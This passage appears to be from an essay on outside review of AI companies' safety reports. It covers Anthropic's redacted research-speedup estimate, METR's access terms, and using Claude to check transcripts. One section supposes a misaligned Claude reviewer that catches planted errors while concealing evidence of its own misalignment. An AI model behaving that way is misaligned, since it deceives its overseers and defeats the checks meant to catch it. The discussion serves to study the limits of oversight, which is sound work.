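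In November, access to the private version of Anthropic's August report let reviewers see how close its verdict was, which they could not have known from the public version alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

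METR could freely share its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but not against showing them to a second reviewer who agrees to keep them secret.

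METR has also worked under different terms, as in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to a copy of METR's posts in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of its review of the February argument about automated research, because it expected Anthropic to revise its report. An appendix explains the differences, so readers can see how the revisions affected METR's assessment.

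Anthropic has since promised embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to the October review before Anthropic announced this plan in *An update on independent evaluators*, and they did not have the level of access described there. They expect different terms in future. McCandlish says that the November work also began before the new programme and is separate from it. Neither review therefore tests the new programme, whose value as independent review will depend largely on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish criticism that Anthropic dislikes.

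### Using Claude as a reviewer

Claude, whose review appears in Anthropic's August report, can read far more than people can. Anthropic had it check 9.2 million transcripts for security incidents, which would have taken a person about 80 years of full-time work at one minute per transcript.

However, Anthropic had also relied on an AI agent for the earlier search, which missed the fourth incident. Preparing for an outside review exposed the error before the reviewers had read anything.

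People can check any error that Claude reports, but a report of no errors is harder to interpret. Anthropic could plant errors in a draft and count how many Claude catches, much as Murray and colleagues tested a human expert. If Claude caught all of 20 planted errors, the 3/n rule would support an upper bound of about 15% on the share of similar errors that it misses.

This test would not rule out the most serious problem, which is that a misaligned Claude could report every planted error but stay silent about evidence of its own misalignment. Running several copies would not help much, because they would probably share the same blind spots and aims. A model from another developer might not share them, but similar training data and methods could still lead both models to make the same mistakes.

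### What review cannot repair

A reviewer can show that evidence is missing but often can't supply it. DeepMind claimed in its safety case that a model lacked dangerous abilities, but its tests recorded what the model did on particular tasks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that tests of behaviour alone can justify such a claim when the stakes are high. More reviewers reading the same results would not supply the missing evidence. METR had far better access at Anthropic, but says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

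Reviewers can also come under pressure. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to see inside the company, so it has a reason not to offend it. The record so far is encouraging, since METR criticised the February argument in May and received much more access in August. Time may be a bigger problem, because one round of reviewing DeepMind's case took four person-months, and a developer in a hurry to release a model will want a quicker answer.

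Even a regulator with legal powers and its own risk models can back down from a safety decision. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year, but they let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown, though the commission's chairman disputed this.
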